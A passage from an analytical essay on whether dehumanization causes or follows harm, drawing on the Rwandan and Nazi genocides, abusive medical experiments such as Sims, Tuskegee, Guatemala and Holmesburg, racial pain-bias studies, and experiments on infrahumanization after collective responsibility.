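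In both genocides, public comparisons of the victims to vermin came before the killing, as we would expect if dehumanization contributed to it. Such comparisons are common in other cases too. Saucier and Akers (2018), in *Democidal Thinking*, analysed texts from twenty campaigns of mass killing and found dehumanization in most of them. But because all of these cases ended in killing, they cannot show how often dehumanizing language is not followed by killing. German settlers in South West Africa wrote about Africans with contempt for years before 1904, and Rwandans used "inyenzi" through long periods without massacres. Such language is worth taking seriously as an early warning, but it would give many false alarms.

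The evidence for the psychological part of the model is much weaker. Many men of Battalion 101 felt intense revulsion at Józefów and shot people anyway. They seem to have overcome it through conformity, alcohol and practice, and by handing much of the later shooting to auxiliaries from eastern Europe. In Straus's survey, pressure from other Hutu accounted for much of what the model attributes to dehumanization.

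Stanton's model is more plausible for people who did not do the killing themselves. A German who thought of Jews as a disease could accept the deportation of his neighbours without overcoming a revulsion against murder, because he never saw a murder. Leaders, too, may decide more easily to kill people whose suffering they have learned to discount. We can learn little from Browning's policemen or Straus's prisoners about these groups, which together far outnumbered the killers.

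### Leader Maynard's objection

Leader Maynard thinks researchers often exaggerate the role of dehumanization in mass killing. He points to the Allied bombing of German cities for comparison. British and American policymakers considered Germans contemptible, he says, but "rarely denied their humanity", and their bombers still killed hundreds of thousands of civilians. The policymakers believed that the bombing would shorten the war and that the enemy deserved it.

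He argues that the ideas that matter most in mass killing are extreme versions of ordinary ideas about security. Hardliners describe civilians as threats and as guilty of serious crimes, deny any shared identity with them, praise killing as tough and dutiful, promise great benefits from it, and insist that there is no alternative. His earlier *Rethinking the Role of Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (2014) included dehumanization among six common ways of justifying atrocity. In the later book, the nearest equivalent is the denial of a shared identity, which can exclude even people regarded as fully human, such as foreigners.

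This describes Rwanda well. The hardliners told Hutu men that they were defending themselves in a war, and calling a neighbour "inyenzi" marked him as an enemy soldier. It also fits the German propaganda of 1941 to 1945, which attributed plans, hatred and threats to Jews. People who accepted these claims had a reason to kill. Believing that someone is a lower form of life gives no such reason, since most people think of frogs that way and leave them alone.

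Lang and other writers had questioned the importance of dehumanization before Leader Maynard's book appeared. Steizinger replied to them in *The Significance of Dehumanization* (2018), arguing that we can understand the role of dehumanization under the Nazis only if we consider their ideology. He examines the doctrine of Alfred Rosenberg, one of the party's main theorists, who combined biological claims with a belief that each race has a soul. Some Nazi ideologues could therefore accept that Jews belonged to the human species while denying that Jews had the kind of soul these ideologues thought made people fully human. Mind-perception surveys would not detect that belief, because someone could hold it without doubting that Jews could think or feel pain.

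Perpetrators also differed in how they saw their victims. *Revisiting Dehumanization through the Lens of Ideology* (Storch, 2025) re-examines the evidence of three prominent critics and treats dehumanization as a process that varies between individuals. This avoids asking whether "the Nazis" or "the Hutu" saw their victims as human, a question with no single answer. The policeman who stopped after talking to the women from Kassel, the one who shot only children, and Stangl, who called his victims "cargo", saw their victims differently, and one man's view could change within a day.

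Believing that a group is dangerous does not by itself explain why the killers murdered babies. An army that fears infiltrators has a reason to shoot men of fighting age. To kill infants too, the killers had to believe that the danger was inherited, as *Kangura* claimed about cockroaches and as Himmler implied about future avengers. This belief fits David Livingstone Smith's idea of a subhuman essence, which passes from parent to child and cannot be lost. Leader Maynard could answer that people can fear a hereditary enemy without thinking him less than human. Himmler's explanation supports that answer, because he feared the children as future avengers and did not suggest that they lacked human minds.

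## How did doctors justify experiments on enslaved, imprisoned and colonized people?

Doctors who experimented on captive people used them to gain knowledge, not out of fear and usually not to punish them. Mind denial seems most likely to matter in this kind of harm. Some doctors did write that their subjects felt or understood little. More often, they argued that the research would help many people, or chose these subjects because they were easy to get.

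### Sims's operations in Alabama

Between 1845 and 1849, J. Marion Sims, a surgeon in Montgomery, operated on enslaved women to find a cure for vesico-vaginal fistula. This hole between the bladder and the vagina can follow a long obstructed labour and makes urine leak constantly. No surgeon could repair it reliably at the time. Sims named three of the women but didn't record the names of several others. *Honoring the enslaved African American foremothers of modern women's health* gives the ages of the three as 19 (Anarcha), 18 (Betsey) and 17 (Lucy).

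Slaveholders wanted a cure because the injury reduced their profits. Sims wrote to planters asking for cases and offered to house the women at his own expense if the owners paid for their clothes and taxes. He recalled in his memoir, *The Story of My Life* (1884), that there was "never a time that I could not, at any day, have had a subject".

Sims operated on Lucy first, without an anaesthetic, while about a dozen doctors watched. In his memoir he called her agony "extreme" and said he had thought she would die. He operated on Anarcha 30 times, according to *The Legacy of James Marion Sims*. When local doctors stopped helping him, he trained the women to assist at each other's operations. In 1849 he closed Anarcha's fistula with silver stitches, and by his own account he cured Lucy and Betsey too.

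Sims's best-known defender is L. Lewis Wall, a surgeon who has performed thousands of fistula operations, according to The Conversation. In *The medical ethics of Dr J Marion Sims* (2006), Wall answered the charge that Sims had exploited women who had not consented. He returned to the subject in *The controversial Dr. J. Marion Sims (1813–1883)* (2020), after New York removed Sims's statue from Central Park. He argues that critics ignore how terrible the injury was, that no effective treatment existed, that the law limited what a doctor treating slaves could do, and that anaesthesia was new and risky. Sims wrote in the 1850s that he had promised the owners he would operate only with the women's full consent.

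*The medical ethics of the 'father of gynaecology', Dr J Marion Sims* (Ojanuga, 1993) emphasizes that the women were powerless. Wall is probably right that some of them wanted the operation, since they had good reason to want a cure. But a woman whose owner had lent her to a surgeon couldn't leave, even after ten failed operations. The only evidence that the women consented comes from Sims, and nobody recorded what they said.

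The evidence about pain is mixed. Doctors first demonstrated ether publicly in October 1846, so we can't infer Sims's beliefs from its absence in the earliest operations. In an 1857 lecture, however, he said he never used anaesthetics for this operation because it was "not painful enough to justify the trouble", which is hard to reconcile with his description of Lucy.

*Students' perceptions on race in medical education and healthcare* says, as many other works do, that J. Marion Sims withheld anaesthesia because he thought Black people felt less pain. This claim goes beyond the evidence, because in New York he also operated repeatedly without anaesthesia on Mary Smith, a poor Irish immigrant. He may have discounted the pain of any patient who had nowhere else to go.

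### Koch's camp on Lake Victoria

Sleeping sickness, a parasitic disease spread by tsetse flies, killed hundreds of thousands of people in the Congo Basin and around Lake Victoria between 1896 and 1906. Between 1901 and 1913, European governments sent fifteen medical missions to Africa to study the disease, according to *Sleeping Sickness Epidemics and Colonial Responses in East and Central Africa, 1900–1940*. Germany sent the bacteriologist Robert Koch, who had recently won a Nobel Prize. *Politics of disease control in Africa* attributes the decision to German officials' alarm about their East African empire.

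In 1906 and 1907, Koch worked mainly on the Ssese Islands, which were under British rule. He injected patients with atoxyl, an arsenic compound that had cured infected laboratory animals. *The history of African trypanosomiasis* records that he treated 1,622 people and found atrophy of the optic nerve, which causes blindness, in 22 of them. He had raised the dose when smaller amounts failed to keep the parasite out of patients' blood. By August 1907, the medical journal note *Sleeping Sickness* was discussing the harmful effects of excessive doses.

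Many patients came to the camp hoping for a cure, and the disease was almost always fatal if untreated. A dying person might reasonably have accepted a risk of blindness, but *Robert Koch*, a biographical article, concludes that his team did not obtain informed consent or make sure that people understood the treatment. Little evidence survives of what interpreters told patients, and the usual histories give totals rather than patients' names.

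Koch went back to Germany in 1907 after recommending that officials isolate infected people in camps. German doctors ran such camps in East Africa until the First World War. British researchers gave similar advice elsewhere, partly for openly economic reasons. *Addressing historical biases and the limits of biomedical commodities* quotes two members of a 1907–08 expedition who examined 9,005 people and recommended moving the infected to a "segregation camp". They expected successful control of the disease to affect "the success of this territory, commercial and industrial". Like Leutwein's reason for sparing the Herero, this one is based on people's value as labour and includes no claim that they lack minds.

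### The Tuskegee syphilis study

From 1932 to 1972, doctors from the United States Public Health Service followed 399 Black men with syphilis in Macon County, Alabama, to see what the disease did without treatment. About 200 men without syphilis served as a comparison. Most of the men were poor sharecroppers. The doctors told them they had "bad blood", a local name for several ailments, and offered them free examinations, hot meals and money for burial. To persuade the men to come in for painful spinal taps, the doctors sent a letter offering "special free treatment".

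White (2020), in *More on the Tuskegee Study of Untreated Syphilis*, corrects some common accounts. Three Black-run institutions, including Tuskegee Institute, coordinated the local work, and the Milbank Memorial Fund, a New York foundation, paid for autopsies and burials. White also points out that some men received treatment, including penicillin, and defends "bad blood" as a culturally sensitive term. But men who were told they had "bad blood" still didn't know they had an infection they might pass to their wives.

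Taliaferro Clark, who planned the Tuskegee syphilis study, thought it a rare opportunity because most infected people in the county were going untreated anyway. Doctors in Norway had already studied untreated white patients, and many American doctors believed that syphilis damaged the heart more and the nerves less in Black patients than in white ones. In *Racism and Research* (1978), the historian Allan Brandt quotes Clark as blaming the county's indifference to treatment partly on the "rather low intelligence" of its Black residents. Another doctor on the study, Oliver Wenger, wrote, "we have no further interest in these patients until they die".

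Clark's argument that the men would go untreated anyway was weak in 1932, since doctors had arsenic-based drugs, although these were slow and often toxic. It no longer held in the 1940s, when the researchers themselves were keeping the men untreated. By the time the army adopted penicillin as its standard treatment for syphilis in June 1944, they had already persuaded the local draft board not to make the men get treatment. John Cutler, a Public Health Service doctor who worked on the study, said in a 1993 documentary that giving the men penicillin would have interfered with the study.

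The researchers published updates on the study in medical journals and didn't hide it from other doctors. It ended after the *Washington Star* ran a report by Jean Heller in July 1972, based on information from Peter Buxtun, a former Public Health Service employee. *Minority Participation in Health Research* (2005) reports that 28 men died directly from syphilis, 40 wives were infected and 19 children were born with the disease.

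The government settled a lawsuit for $10 million in 1974, and President Clinton apologized in 1997. At the White House ceremony, Herman Shaw, a survivor, said that the subjects had been "hardworking men, not boys".

### From Terre Haute to Guatemala

Cutler had earlier led a project in Guatemala that went further than withholding treatment. *"Ethically Impossible" STD Research in Guatemala from 1946 to 1948* (Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues, 2011) reports that between 1946 and 1948 he and his colleagues deliberately exposed 1,308 people to syphilis, gonorrhoea or chancroid. The subjects were mainly soldiers, prisoners and psychiatric patients. The researchers also infected sex workers so that they would pass on the diseases. The aim was to find a better way to protect American servicemen.

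The researchers documented treatment for only 678 of the people they exposed. They also ran diagnostic tests on 5,128 people, including 1,384 children, whom they did not deliberately infect. They recorded 83 deaths during the experiments, but the commission couldn't determine how many the research caused.

The commission's staff found no record that the women, the soldiers or the people in the diagnostic tests had consented. The researchers infected a sex worker named María Luisa eleven times within about a year, and there is no evidence that they treated her. In August 1948, Cutler infected a psychiatric patient named Berta again when she seemed close to death, and she died four days later.

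The researchers had handled consent differently in 1943 and 1944, when they tried to infect 241 federal prisoners in Terre Haute, Indiana, with gonorrhoea. They accepted only volunteers aged 21 or over, described the risks in a written form that included slang terms for the disease, and paid each man $100. Joseph Moore, who chaired the committee behind the project, ruled out psychiatric patients because they were "incapable of providing voluntary consent". Cutler ran the prison experiments, and Moore later chaired the panel that approved the research in Guatemala.

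The risks to Cutler and Moore had changed within two years, but their views on whether people can refuse an infection probably had not. Their colleague John Mahoney wrote in 1947 that such work was impractical in the United States, and he praised Guatemala for its "relatively fixed" population and cooperative officials. The commission judged that the researchers also had less reason to worry about lawsuits and bad publicity there.

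Contempt made it easier for doctors to ignore objections. Prisoners disrupted Cutler's plans by resisting giving blood every week or two. They thought it weakened them and that they weren't getting enough food to make up for it. This was a sensible concern for hungry men, but Cutler described them as "uneducated and superstitious".

Cutler left Guatemala in December 1948, but others continued the diagnostic tests until 1953. The historian Susan Reverby found his papers in 2003 and presented her findings in 2010. President Obama apologized to Guatemala's president that October. The commission's chair, Amy Gutmann, said the researchers had violated medical ethics "even as judged against the researchers' own recognition" of its requirements (Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues).

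### Holmesburg Prison

Albert Kligman, a dermatologist at the University of Pennsylvania, and his colleagues ran tests on inmates of Philadelphia's Holmesburg Prison from 1951 to 1974. Allen Hornblum, who had taught at the prison, told the story in *Acres of Skin* (1998), named after Kligman's description of what he saw on his first visit. Kligman's team tested cosmetics, skin treatments and drugs for private companies, and mind-altering chemicals for the army. For Dow Chemical, Kligman put dioxin, a toxic chemical, on the skin of about 70 men. Most received the low doses Dow had specified, but he gave a later group of ten a dose 468 times higher.

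Nobody knows how many inmates took part, but nearly 300 joined a lawsuit in 2000, which the courts dismissed because the claims came too late. Many of the subjects were Black. Leodus Jones and Yusef Anthony were among those who later spoke publicly about the tests.

The men signed forms, but many said afterwards that nobody had told them what the substances were or what harm they might do. The tests paid much better than prison jobs. Many inmates were still awaiting trial and needed money for bail. Kligman later said that paying prisoners had been normal practice and that, so far as he knew, no volunteer had suffered lasting harm.

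American prisoners also had reasons besides money to take part in experiments. *Stakeholder-engaged research is necessary across the criminal-legal spectrum* describes a Mississippi experiment that rewarded subjects with early parole, and research from around 1970 in which prisoners said that taking part gave them protection and doctors who cared about them. One of its quotations reads, "In part the research team has replaced the real family." A prisoner who volunteered for these reasons may have judged his situation correctly, but he was under pressure because his other choices were so bad.

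The Holmesburg programme ended in 1974, after the Tuskegee revelations had led Congress to hold hearings on human experiments.

### Which reasons denied a mind

The reasons doctors gave, or that others gave for them, can be sorted by what they deny about the subject.

| Reason | Example | What it denies |
|---|---|---|
| They hardly feel it | Nineteenth-century doctors who thought Black patients could bear surgery with little pain | Feeling |
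| They don't understand what is good for them | Cutler on the prisoners who resisted giving blood | Judgement |
| They are only research material | Wenger's lack of interest in the men until they died | Moral standing |
| They are available and won't leave | Sims's supply of subjects, Mahoney's "fixed" population | Nothing about the mind |
| The results will help the subjects or other people | Sims's cure, Koch's drug, protection for soldiers | Nothing about the mind |
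| They owe a debt to society | A common defence of research on prisoners | Nothing about the mind |

Samuel Cartwright and other proslavery doctors claimed that Black people were insensitive to pain, but few of the researchers in these five cases did. Sims came closest, in his lecture. The Tuskegee and Guatemala researchers studied diseases because those diseases made people ill.

Denying people's judgement was more useful to doctors, since a doctor who thinks people can't understand an experiment has an excuse not to ask their permission. But the Tuskegee doctors' own letters undermine that excuse. The doctors promised treatment because they expected the men to weigh the offer, and to stay at home if told the truth.

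Doctors could deny their subjects moral standing without doubting that they could think or feel. John Heller, who directed the Public Health Service's venereal disease work in the 1940s, later told the historian James Jones that the Tuskegee men were "clinical material, not sick people". Such indifference is typical of mechanistic dehumanization.

The argument that prisoners owed a debt to society depends on recognizing their agency, because only someone responsible for his actions can owe such a debt. The argument didn't apply to Holmesburg inmates who had not been convicted.

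All these doctors needed subjects whose bodies resembled other people's. Sims expected the operation he developed on enslaved women to work on free white women, and it did. Cutler tested a preventive wash on Guatemalans because he thought it would work on Americans. Kligman tested products that companies planned to sell to the public. The Tuskegee doctors are a partial exception because they expected some racial differences, but they too thought they could learn how syphilis develops by studying the men.

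In *Medical Bondage* (2017), the historian Deirdre Cooper Owens writes that doctors who experimented on enslaved women saw them as "medical superbodies". The doctors considered these women inferior but used them to learn how to treat everyone. If an enslaved woman's tissue healed as other women's did, it is reasonable to expect that surgery hurt her as much.

Many of these doctors may have been persuaded simply because subjects were available and the experiments promised some benefit, though some of their reasons may have been excuses they found afterwards. But the subjects were available only because slaveholders, colonial governments or prison officials already controlled them, so a doctor could take advantage of other people's contempt for them without feeling much himself.

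### Beliefs about pain among medical students

The old claim that Black people feel less pain outlasted slavery. In *Racial bias in pain assessment and treatment recommendations*, Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016) tested whether Americans still believed in such differences and whether these beliefs affected how they judged pain. They cite earlier research in which doctors underestimated the pain of 47 per cent of Black patients and 33.5 per cent of other patients. In an emergency department, 57 per cent of Black patients with broken limbs received painkillers, compared with 74 per cent of white patients who reported similar pain.

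The researchers gave participants fifteen statements about biological differences between Black and white people, eleven of which were false. The table shows three of the false statements and the percentage of white participants who rated each one at least "possibly true".

| Statement about Black people | Public (92) | First-year students (63) | Second-year (72) | Third-year (59) | Residents (28) |
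|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less sensitive nerve endings | 20 | 8 | 14 | 0 | 4 |
| Thicker skin | 58 | 40 | 42 | 22 | 25 |
| Blood that clots faster | 39 | 29 | 17 | 3 | 4 |

In the first study, 92 white adults recruited online rated how much pain a Black or a white person would feel in eighteen situations, such as slamming a hand in a car door. Those who believed more of the false statements gave lower ratings to the Black person, while those who believed few made no distinction.

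The second study involved 222 white medical students and residents (doctors in specialist training). Each read about a Black patient and a white patient, one with a kidney stone and the other with a broken ankle. The researchers varied which patient had which problem. Participants rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and recommended a treatment. The researchers counted a recommendation as accurate if it included a narcotic, which most of a panel of ten experienced doctors had said they would prescribe.

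Participants who believed more of the false statements (one standard deviation above average) rated the Black patient's pain about half a point lower than the white patient's. They were also about 15 percentage points less accurate in treating the Black patient. Those who believed fewer (one standard deviation below average) rated the Black patient's pain about half a point higher and treated both patients equally well. These differences in pain ratings roughly cancelled out, so the trainees as a whole did not rate Black patients' pain lower.

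This finding is often exaggerated. About half of the trainees accepted at least one of the eleven false statements as possibly true, but far fewer accepted the one about nerve endings, which comes closest to a claim about feeling. The effects were small, and some alternative analyses of the treatment result fell just short of statistical significance. Trainees who believed the statements more strongly rated the white patient's pain higher, but they did not rate the Black patient's pain lower. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the bias may reflect extra sympathy for white patients rather than callousness towards Black ones.

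The bias also doesn't seem to depend on open hostility. One of the researchers said in a University of Virginia press release (2016) that many people who reject prejudice still believe in these biological differences. In earlier experiments, reported in *Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others' Pain*, Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz (2012) found that both white and Black Americans, including nurses, assumed that Black people felt less pain, and traced this assumption to perceived social status rather than race itself. People may think that hardship toughens those who go through it, which would make people seem less in need of relief the more they had been mistreated.

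Follow-up research gives partial support. The working paper *False beliefs are associated with racial bias in pain assessment and treatment* (Trawalter, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) reports the link among white trainees but not among others. It comes from the same research group, so it is not an independent replication. *Perceptual contributions to racial bias in pain recognition* (Peter Mende-Siedlecki and colleagues, 2019) found that white participants needed to see a stronger expression of pain on a Black face than on a white one before they recognized it. This supports a bias in noticing pain, but the study didn't test whether false beliefs about biology cause that bias.

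### Apologies since 2020

Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's medical organization, apologized for Kligman's research in 2021, and the city of Philadelphia apologized to the Holmesburg subjects in October 2022. In June 2022, the Milbank Memorial Fund apologized to descendants of the Tuskegee men for its part in the study. The fund had paid for burials on condition that families allowed autopsies, which gave the researchers their final data.

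Guatemalan survivors and relatives have had less success in American courts. A judge dismissed their claim against the United States government in 2012. In 2022 another judge ruled against them in a suit that accused Johns Hopkins University, the Rockefeller Foundation and the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb of helping to plan or support the experiments.

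## Does dehumanization come before the harm or after it?

People sometimes think less of their victims after harming them. Some Rwandan killers described this change, and a few experiments have produced something like it on a small scale. But three recent experiments failed to find the version psychologists cite most often, and there is little direct evidence that excusing one harm makes the next one easier.

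On this account, the harm starts for some other reason, such as profit, fear or an order. The people who caused it or gained from it then feel guilty or begin to doubt that they are decent. They feel better if they decide that the victims hardly suffered or barely understood what was happening.

### Guilt and self-justification

The psychologist Leon Festinger proposed in 1957 that people find it unpleasant to hold conflicting beliefs, and that they reduce this "cognitive dissonance" by changing whichever belief is easiest to change. For example, a landlord who has evicted a family might believe both that he is a good man and that he has made innocent people miserable. He could let the family return or pay them compensation, but it is easier to change a belief. He can do this without denying anything about their minds, by telling himself that he had no choice or that they deserved it, or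 he can tell himself that people like them are used to moving and don't mind.

In a 1959 experiment, Festinger and James Carlsmith gave students an hour of dull tasks, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next student that the tasks were fun. Those who got $1 later rated the tasks as more enjoyable. Festinger argued that $20 was reason enough to lie, while students who lied for $1 had to persuade themselves that what they had said was almost true. If the same applies to harm, a soldier with a direct order has less need to think badly of his victims than a volunteer does.

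But the role of choice is now in doubt. In 2024, David Vaidis and colleagues reported a test in 39 laboratories with almost 5,000 participants, who wrote essays in favour of a policy they opposed. Writing the essay shifted their opinions towards the policy. Dissonance theory predicts a larger shift among participants who were told they were free to refuse, but they shifted no more than those who were simply told to write.

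Bandura's theory of moral disengagement covers many of the same excuses, which he argues people can use before acting as well as afterwards. Dissonance can also begin before the harm, once someone has decided to do it. An official who calls villagers subhuman a week before he burns their village may be excusing a decision he has already made, so contempt can come before the violence without having caused it.

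### Why a survey fits both orders

Suppose a prison has 100 guards, and half of them begin beating prisoners in February. In March, a researcher asks every guard how much the prisoners can suffer, on a scale from 0 to 100. The guards who beat prisoners answer 50 on average, and the others answer 70. The table uses invented numbers to show three histories that would produce this result.

| What happened | January: guards who later beat prisoners | January: other guards | March: guards who beat prisoners | March: other guards |
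|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind denial came first | 50 | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| Mind denial came afterwards | 70 | 70 | 50 | 70 |
| Both | 60 | 70 | 50 | 70 |

A survey in March can't show whether guards dehumanized the men before or after beating them, however many guards it includes. Most studies that use the Ascent scale have this limitation. Adding a question about dislike doesn't help, since guards may also come to dislike men after beating them.

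### Responsibility for mass killing

Castano and Giner-Sorolla (2006) report the main experiments on dehumanization after harm in *Not quite human*. They reminded participants of mass killing by the participants' own group, or told them about an invented case, and then measured how much participants infrahumanized the victims. They did not ask participants to harm anyone.

In the first experiment, participants read about the deaths of many extraterrestrials. In one version humans were responsible for the killing, and in another they were not. Participants then rated how much the extraterrestrials felt each of 59 emotions, on a five-point scale. The researchers compared these answers with earlier ratings of how uniquely human each emotion is. Participants who read that humans were responsible attributed fewer of the more uniquely human emotions to the extraterrestrials.

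Two further experiments used real history. British participants rated Indigenous Australians, and Americans of European descent rated Native Americans. The results were broadly similar. Castano and Giner-Sorolla found that knowing many people had died did not produce the effect unless participants also saw their own group as responsible. This counts against the idea that reading about mass death simply makes victims seem remote.

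Participants who read that their group was responsible also felt more collective guilt, but guilt was unrelated to infrahumanization. This doesn't fit well with the simplest version of the theory, in which denying the victims' humanity relieves guilt, because participants who denied more should then have felt less guilty. Two effects may have cancelled out, if guilt made people more inclined to infrahumanize and infrahumanizing then made them feel less guilty. Castano and Giner-Sorolla suggest instead that infrahumanizing victims restores a person's composure, and that someone can do this while also supporting reparations.

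Sabina Čehajić and colleagues reported similar findings in 2009. Serbian participants rated Bosnian Muslims on sixteen emotions, and those reminded of Serb responsibility for the genocide of the 1990s gave lower ratings for uniquely human emotions. Chileans of European descent also gave Indigenous Chileans lower ratings for these emotions when encouraged to feel responsible for colonial harm.

These results are weaker than their many citations suggest. They show infrahumanization only if responsibility lowers ratings of uniquely human emotions more than ratings of emotions shared with animals. If it lowers both equally, participants may only think that the victims are less emotional. In the alien experiment, this difference fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (the paper gives "*p* < .06"), though it was significant in the second experiment. In the Serbian study, *p* was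 0.08, and in the Chilean one it was 0.83, which is no evidence of a difference. The samples were also limited, since the two experiments by Castano and Giner-Sorolla whose test results are given here used fairly small groups of psychology students, and the Chilean participants were teenagers at one school.

### Three attempts to repeat the finding

In *Does feeling collective responsibility for intergroup harm lead to infrahumanization?*, Brennan, Enock and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in cases that concern British people today. The York researchers registered their plans in advance and recruited 252 British adults for each of three experiments.

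The first was about people in Lagos, Nigeria. One group of participants read how climate change was harming the city and how British people had contributed to it. Another group read the same account of the harm, followed by a text that blamed multinational oil companies. The third read about life in Lagos, with no mention of harm. All participants then rated, from 0 to 100, how much residents typically felt each of the sixteen emotions from the Serbian study.

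| Emotions | British people responsible | Oil companies responsible | No harm mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant, uniquely human | 53.9 | 50.7 | 64.8 |
| Unpleasant, uniquely human | 43.6 | 44.8 | 34.1 |
| Pleasant, shared with animals | 52.4 | 48.9 | 64.3 |
| Unpleasant, shared with animals | 67.7 | 67.7 | 43.1 |

The first two columns are the important comparison, and none of the differences between them is significant. For pleasant human emotions, participants who read about British responsibility actually gave slightly higher ratings. But reading about harm, whoever was to blame, made participants think that people in Lagos felt more sadness, fear and shame, and less joy and hope.

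The second experiment had the same result with workers in the supply chains of cheap clothing. Some participants read about British demand for the clothes, and others read about executives who put profit before safety. Across the two experiments, a Bayesian analysis favoured no difference in unpleasant human emotions by a little over 5 to 1. The ratio for pleasant human emotions was under 3 to 1, which is weak support.

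The third experiment returned to Lagos but used 64 emotions, as in the longer lists of Castano and Giner-Sorolla. Their original list no longer exists. Participants first rated how uniquely human each emotion was. If responsibility causes infrahumanization, ratings of the outgroup's emotions should fall more steeply with humanness among participants who read about British responsibility. For each extra point of humanness, the rating fell by 0.13 points in that group, 0.20 in the group that read about oil companies, and 0.15 in the group that read nothing about harm. The fall was smallest in the British responsibility group, where the theory predicts the largest, but the differences between groups were not significant.

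This design also has limits. The third analysis treated the average rating of each emotion as one data point, so each slope was based on only about sixty points, and the analysis could have missed a small effect. The contrast in responsibility was also modest. In the first experiment, participants rated British responsibility at 63 out of 100 after reading about it and at 44 after reading about oil companies. Sharing the blame for a warmer climate is also very different from belonging to a nation that committed genocide. Brennan and colleagues accept that the effect may exist in other settings, and they tested only infrahumanization, not open contempt. Still, these participants didn't think that the people who sew cheap clothes feel little, even though someone who buys those clothes has an obvious motive to think so.

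### When people do the harm themselves

Sharing in a nation's guilt is different from personally hurting someone. In a 1964 experiment, David Glass gave some students flattering results on a personality test. Those who then freely agreed to give another student electric shocks liked him less afterwards, which fits the idea that people who think well of themselves have more to defend. This doesn't show that they dehumanized him, because Glass measured liking, and a student can find his victim unpleasant without doubting that the shocks hurt.

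Rai and colleagues asked people to imagine harming a stranger and measured how much mind they attributed to him. Only those who imagined doing it for money attributed less. This makes sense if people need an excuse for harming someone out of greed but not for harming someone in the name of justice. However, nobody in the experiment hurt anyone, and imagined guilt may differ from real guilt.

Real harm is easier to study with animals. In 2010, Steve Loughnan, Nick Haslam and Brock Bastian gave participants either dried beef or nuts, then asked them about a cow. Those who had eaten beef thought the cow deserved less moral concern, though eating beef only indirectly affected how much they thought it could suffer. In 2012, Bastian and colleagues found that people who expected to eat meat soon attributed less mind to the animal it came from, and that this denial made them less uncomfortable. The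 participants hadn't eaten yet, so the excuse came before the act. However, eating beef is normal and legal, and people may find it much harder to persuade themselves that another person has no feelings.

Some people respond to their own wrongdoing in the opposite way. Vaes and Bastian found that people who had harmed someone saw themselves as less human. They recovered their sense of being fully human by restoring the other person's humanity, unless that person rejected their attempt to reconcile. Unlike a friend or colleague, a textile worker abroad or a man in a mass grave cannot accept an apology. If this difference matters, excuses should be most common where perpetrators cannot make amends, but nobody seems to have tested this.

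The same question arises with everyday rejection, a mild harm that people do often. *You Are Not Selected* (2024), by Gert-Jan Lelieveld and colleagues, reports two field studies of the association between dehumanization and social rejection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites it when discussing how people rationalize violence after committing it. As with the prison survey, though, an association doesn't show which came first, because people may reject applicants they already see as less human. To find out, researchers would need ratings from before anyone made a decision.

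### Killers who changed in Rwanda

In *Three Stories and Three Questions about Participation in Genocide*, Luft (2020) argues that many Rwandan killers did not begin by seeing Tutsi as less than human. Several former combatants she interviewed at a demobilization centre said they had killed in a group and also saved a relative. Some had joined an attack to prove they weren't traitors.

Scott Straus's interviews contain similar stories. One man asked a local official to spare his Tutsi parents-in-law. The official agreed on conditions and put the man at the front of the next attack. Another man said the authorities would leave his friends alone only if he and others killed the rest of the people on a list. Luft rightly concludes that these men could still distinguish among Tutsi early in the genocide, but a man's wish to save his in-laws is little evidence of how he sees strangers.

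In Luft's account, killing then changed the killers. One participant in the genocide said that people "became increasingly habituated" and were no longer afraid. She also quotes a killer who told Jean Hatzfeld that "the more we saw people die, the less we thought about their lives". She therefore argues that dehumanization can follow participation in violence, and in the title of a 2023 article she describes it as "a consequence, not a cause".

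This is the best evidence from real killing, but it has several weaknesses. The longest passage that Luft quotes from Hatzfeld joins remarks from four pages of his book, so it doesn't record how one man changed. Luft herself notes that another scholar, Lee Ann Fujii, criticized Hatzfeld for not explaining how his presence might have affected the men's answers. The men were also remembering events from years earlier. A killer who says that his heart stopped, or that the devil seized him, may be trying to excuse himself to the interviewer.

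Habituation isn't always mind denial, either. A man who is no longer afraid or sickened may still know that his victim is terrified. The change also doesn't have to be permanent. Luft (2014) describes a man named Olivier who took part in massacres but pointed a neighbour's little boy towards safety when he met him alone. Olivier explained that it was hard to save anyone "when you were in a big group". He had killed other people but could still see that this child needed help.

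### How to tell the two orders apart

The most direct method is to question the same people several times. If *D* is how strongly they deny the victims' minds and *H* is how much harm they do, researchers can fit two equations:

*D* next month = *a* × (*D* now) + *b* × (*H* now)

*H* next month = *c* × (*H* now) + *d* × (*D* now)

Here *b* measures whether harm leads to later mind denial, and *d* measures whether mind denial leads to later harm. If only *b* is above zero, dehumanization is an excuse for harm already done, but it may be a cause if only *d* is above zero. A loop, in which each leads to more of the other, requires both to be above zero. However, a third factor that changes over time, such as a worsening war, could raise both numbers, so repeated surveys can't replace experiments.

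To test whether harming someone leads people to deny his mind, researchers could randomly assign some participants to do a mild but real harm, such as taking money from a stranger, and others to only watch the stranger lose the same amount. They would ask both groups how much he can think and feel, before and after the loss. They would also ask whether he is likeable or deserved it, to distinguish mind denial from ordinary blame. They could then give everyone another chance to take his money, to test whether mind denial leads to further harm.

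Historians have to rely on dated documents to tell which came first. Sepúlveda wrote his defence of conquest more than twenty years after Cortés took Mexico, whereas German contempt for Africans is on record well before the war of 1904. Private papers are more useful than published ones, because a pamphleteer may be writing for an audience. Historians also need to date the decision to do harm, not just the act. Nazi propaganda began using fewer words for Jewish feelings before the mass shootings, but this followed years of robbery, exclusion and violence, so it could still have been partly an excuse for harm already done.

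### Whether the two orders form a loop

*Back to basics*, by Zlobina, Bettinsoli and colleagues, treats dehumanization as both a cause and a consequence of human rights violations. Experiments by Rai and colleagues on harm for money give some support to each direction. But the experiments used different participants and measures, so together they don't prove that dehumanizing a victim leads someone to harm them and that the harm then leads the same person to dehumanize the victim further.

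A loop also doesn't have to get worse. In the equations above, suppose *a* and *c* are 0.7, *b* and *d* are 0.2, and one incident raises harm and mind denial by 1 point above their usual levels. Both are 0.9 points above those levels after one month and 0.81 after two, and they gradually return to normal. If *b* and *d* are 0.4 instead, both are 1.1 points above after one month and 1.21 after two, and they keep rising. Weak links in both directions would make harm last longer without leading to atrocity.

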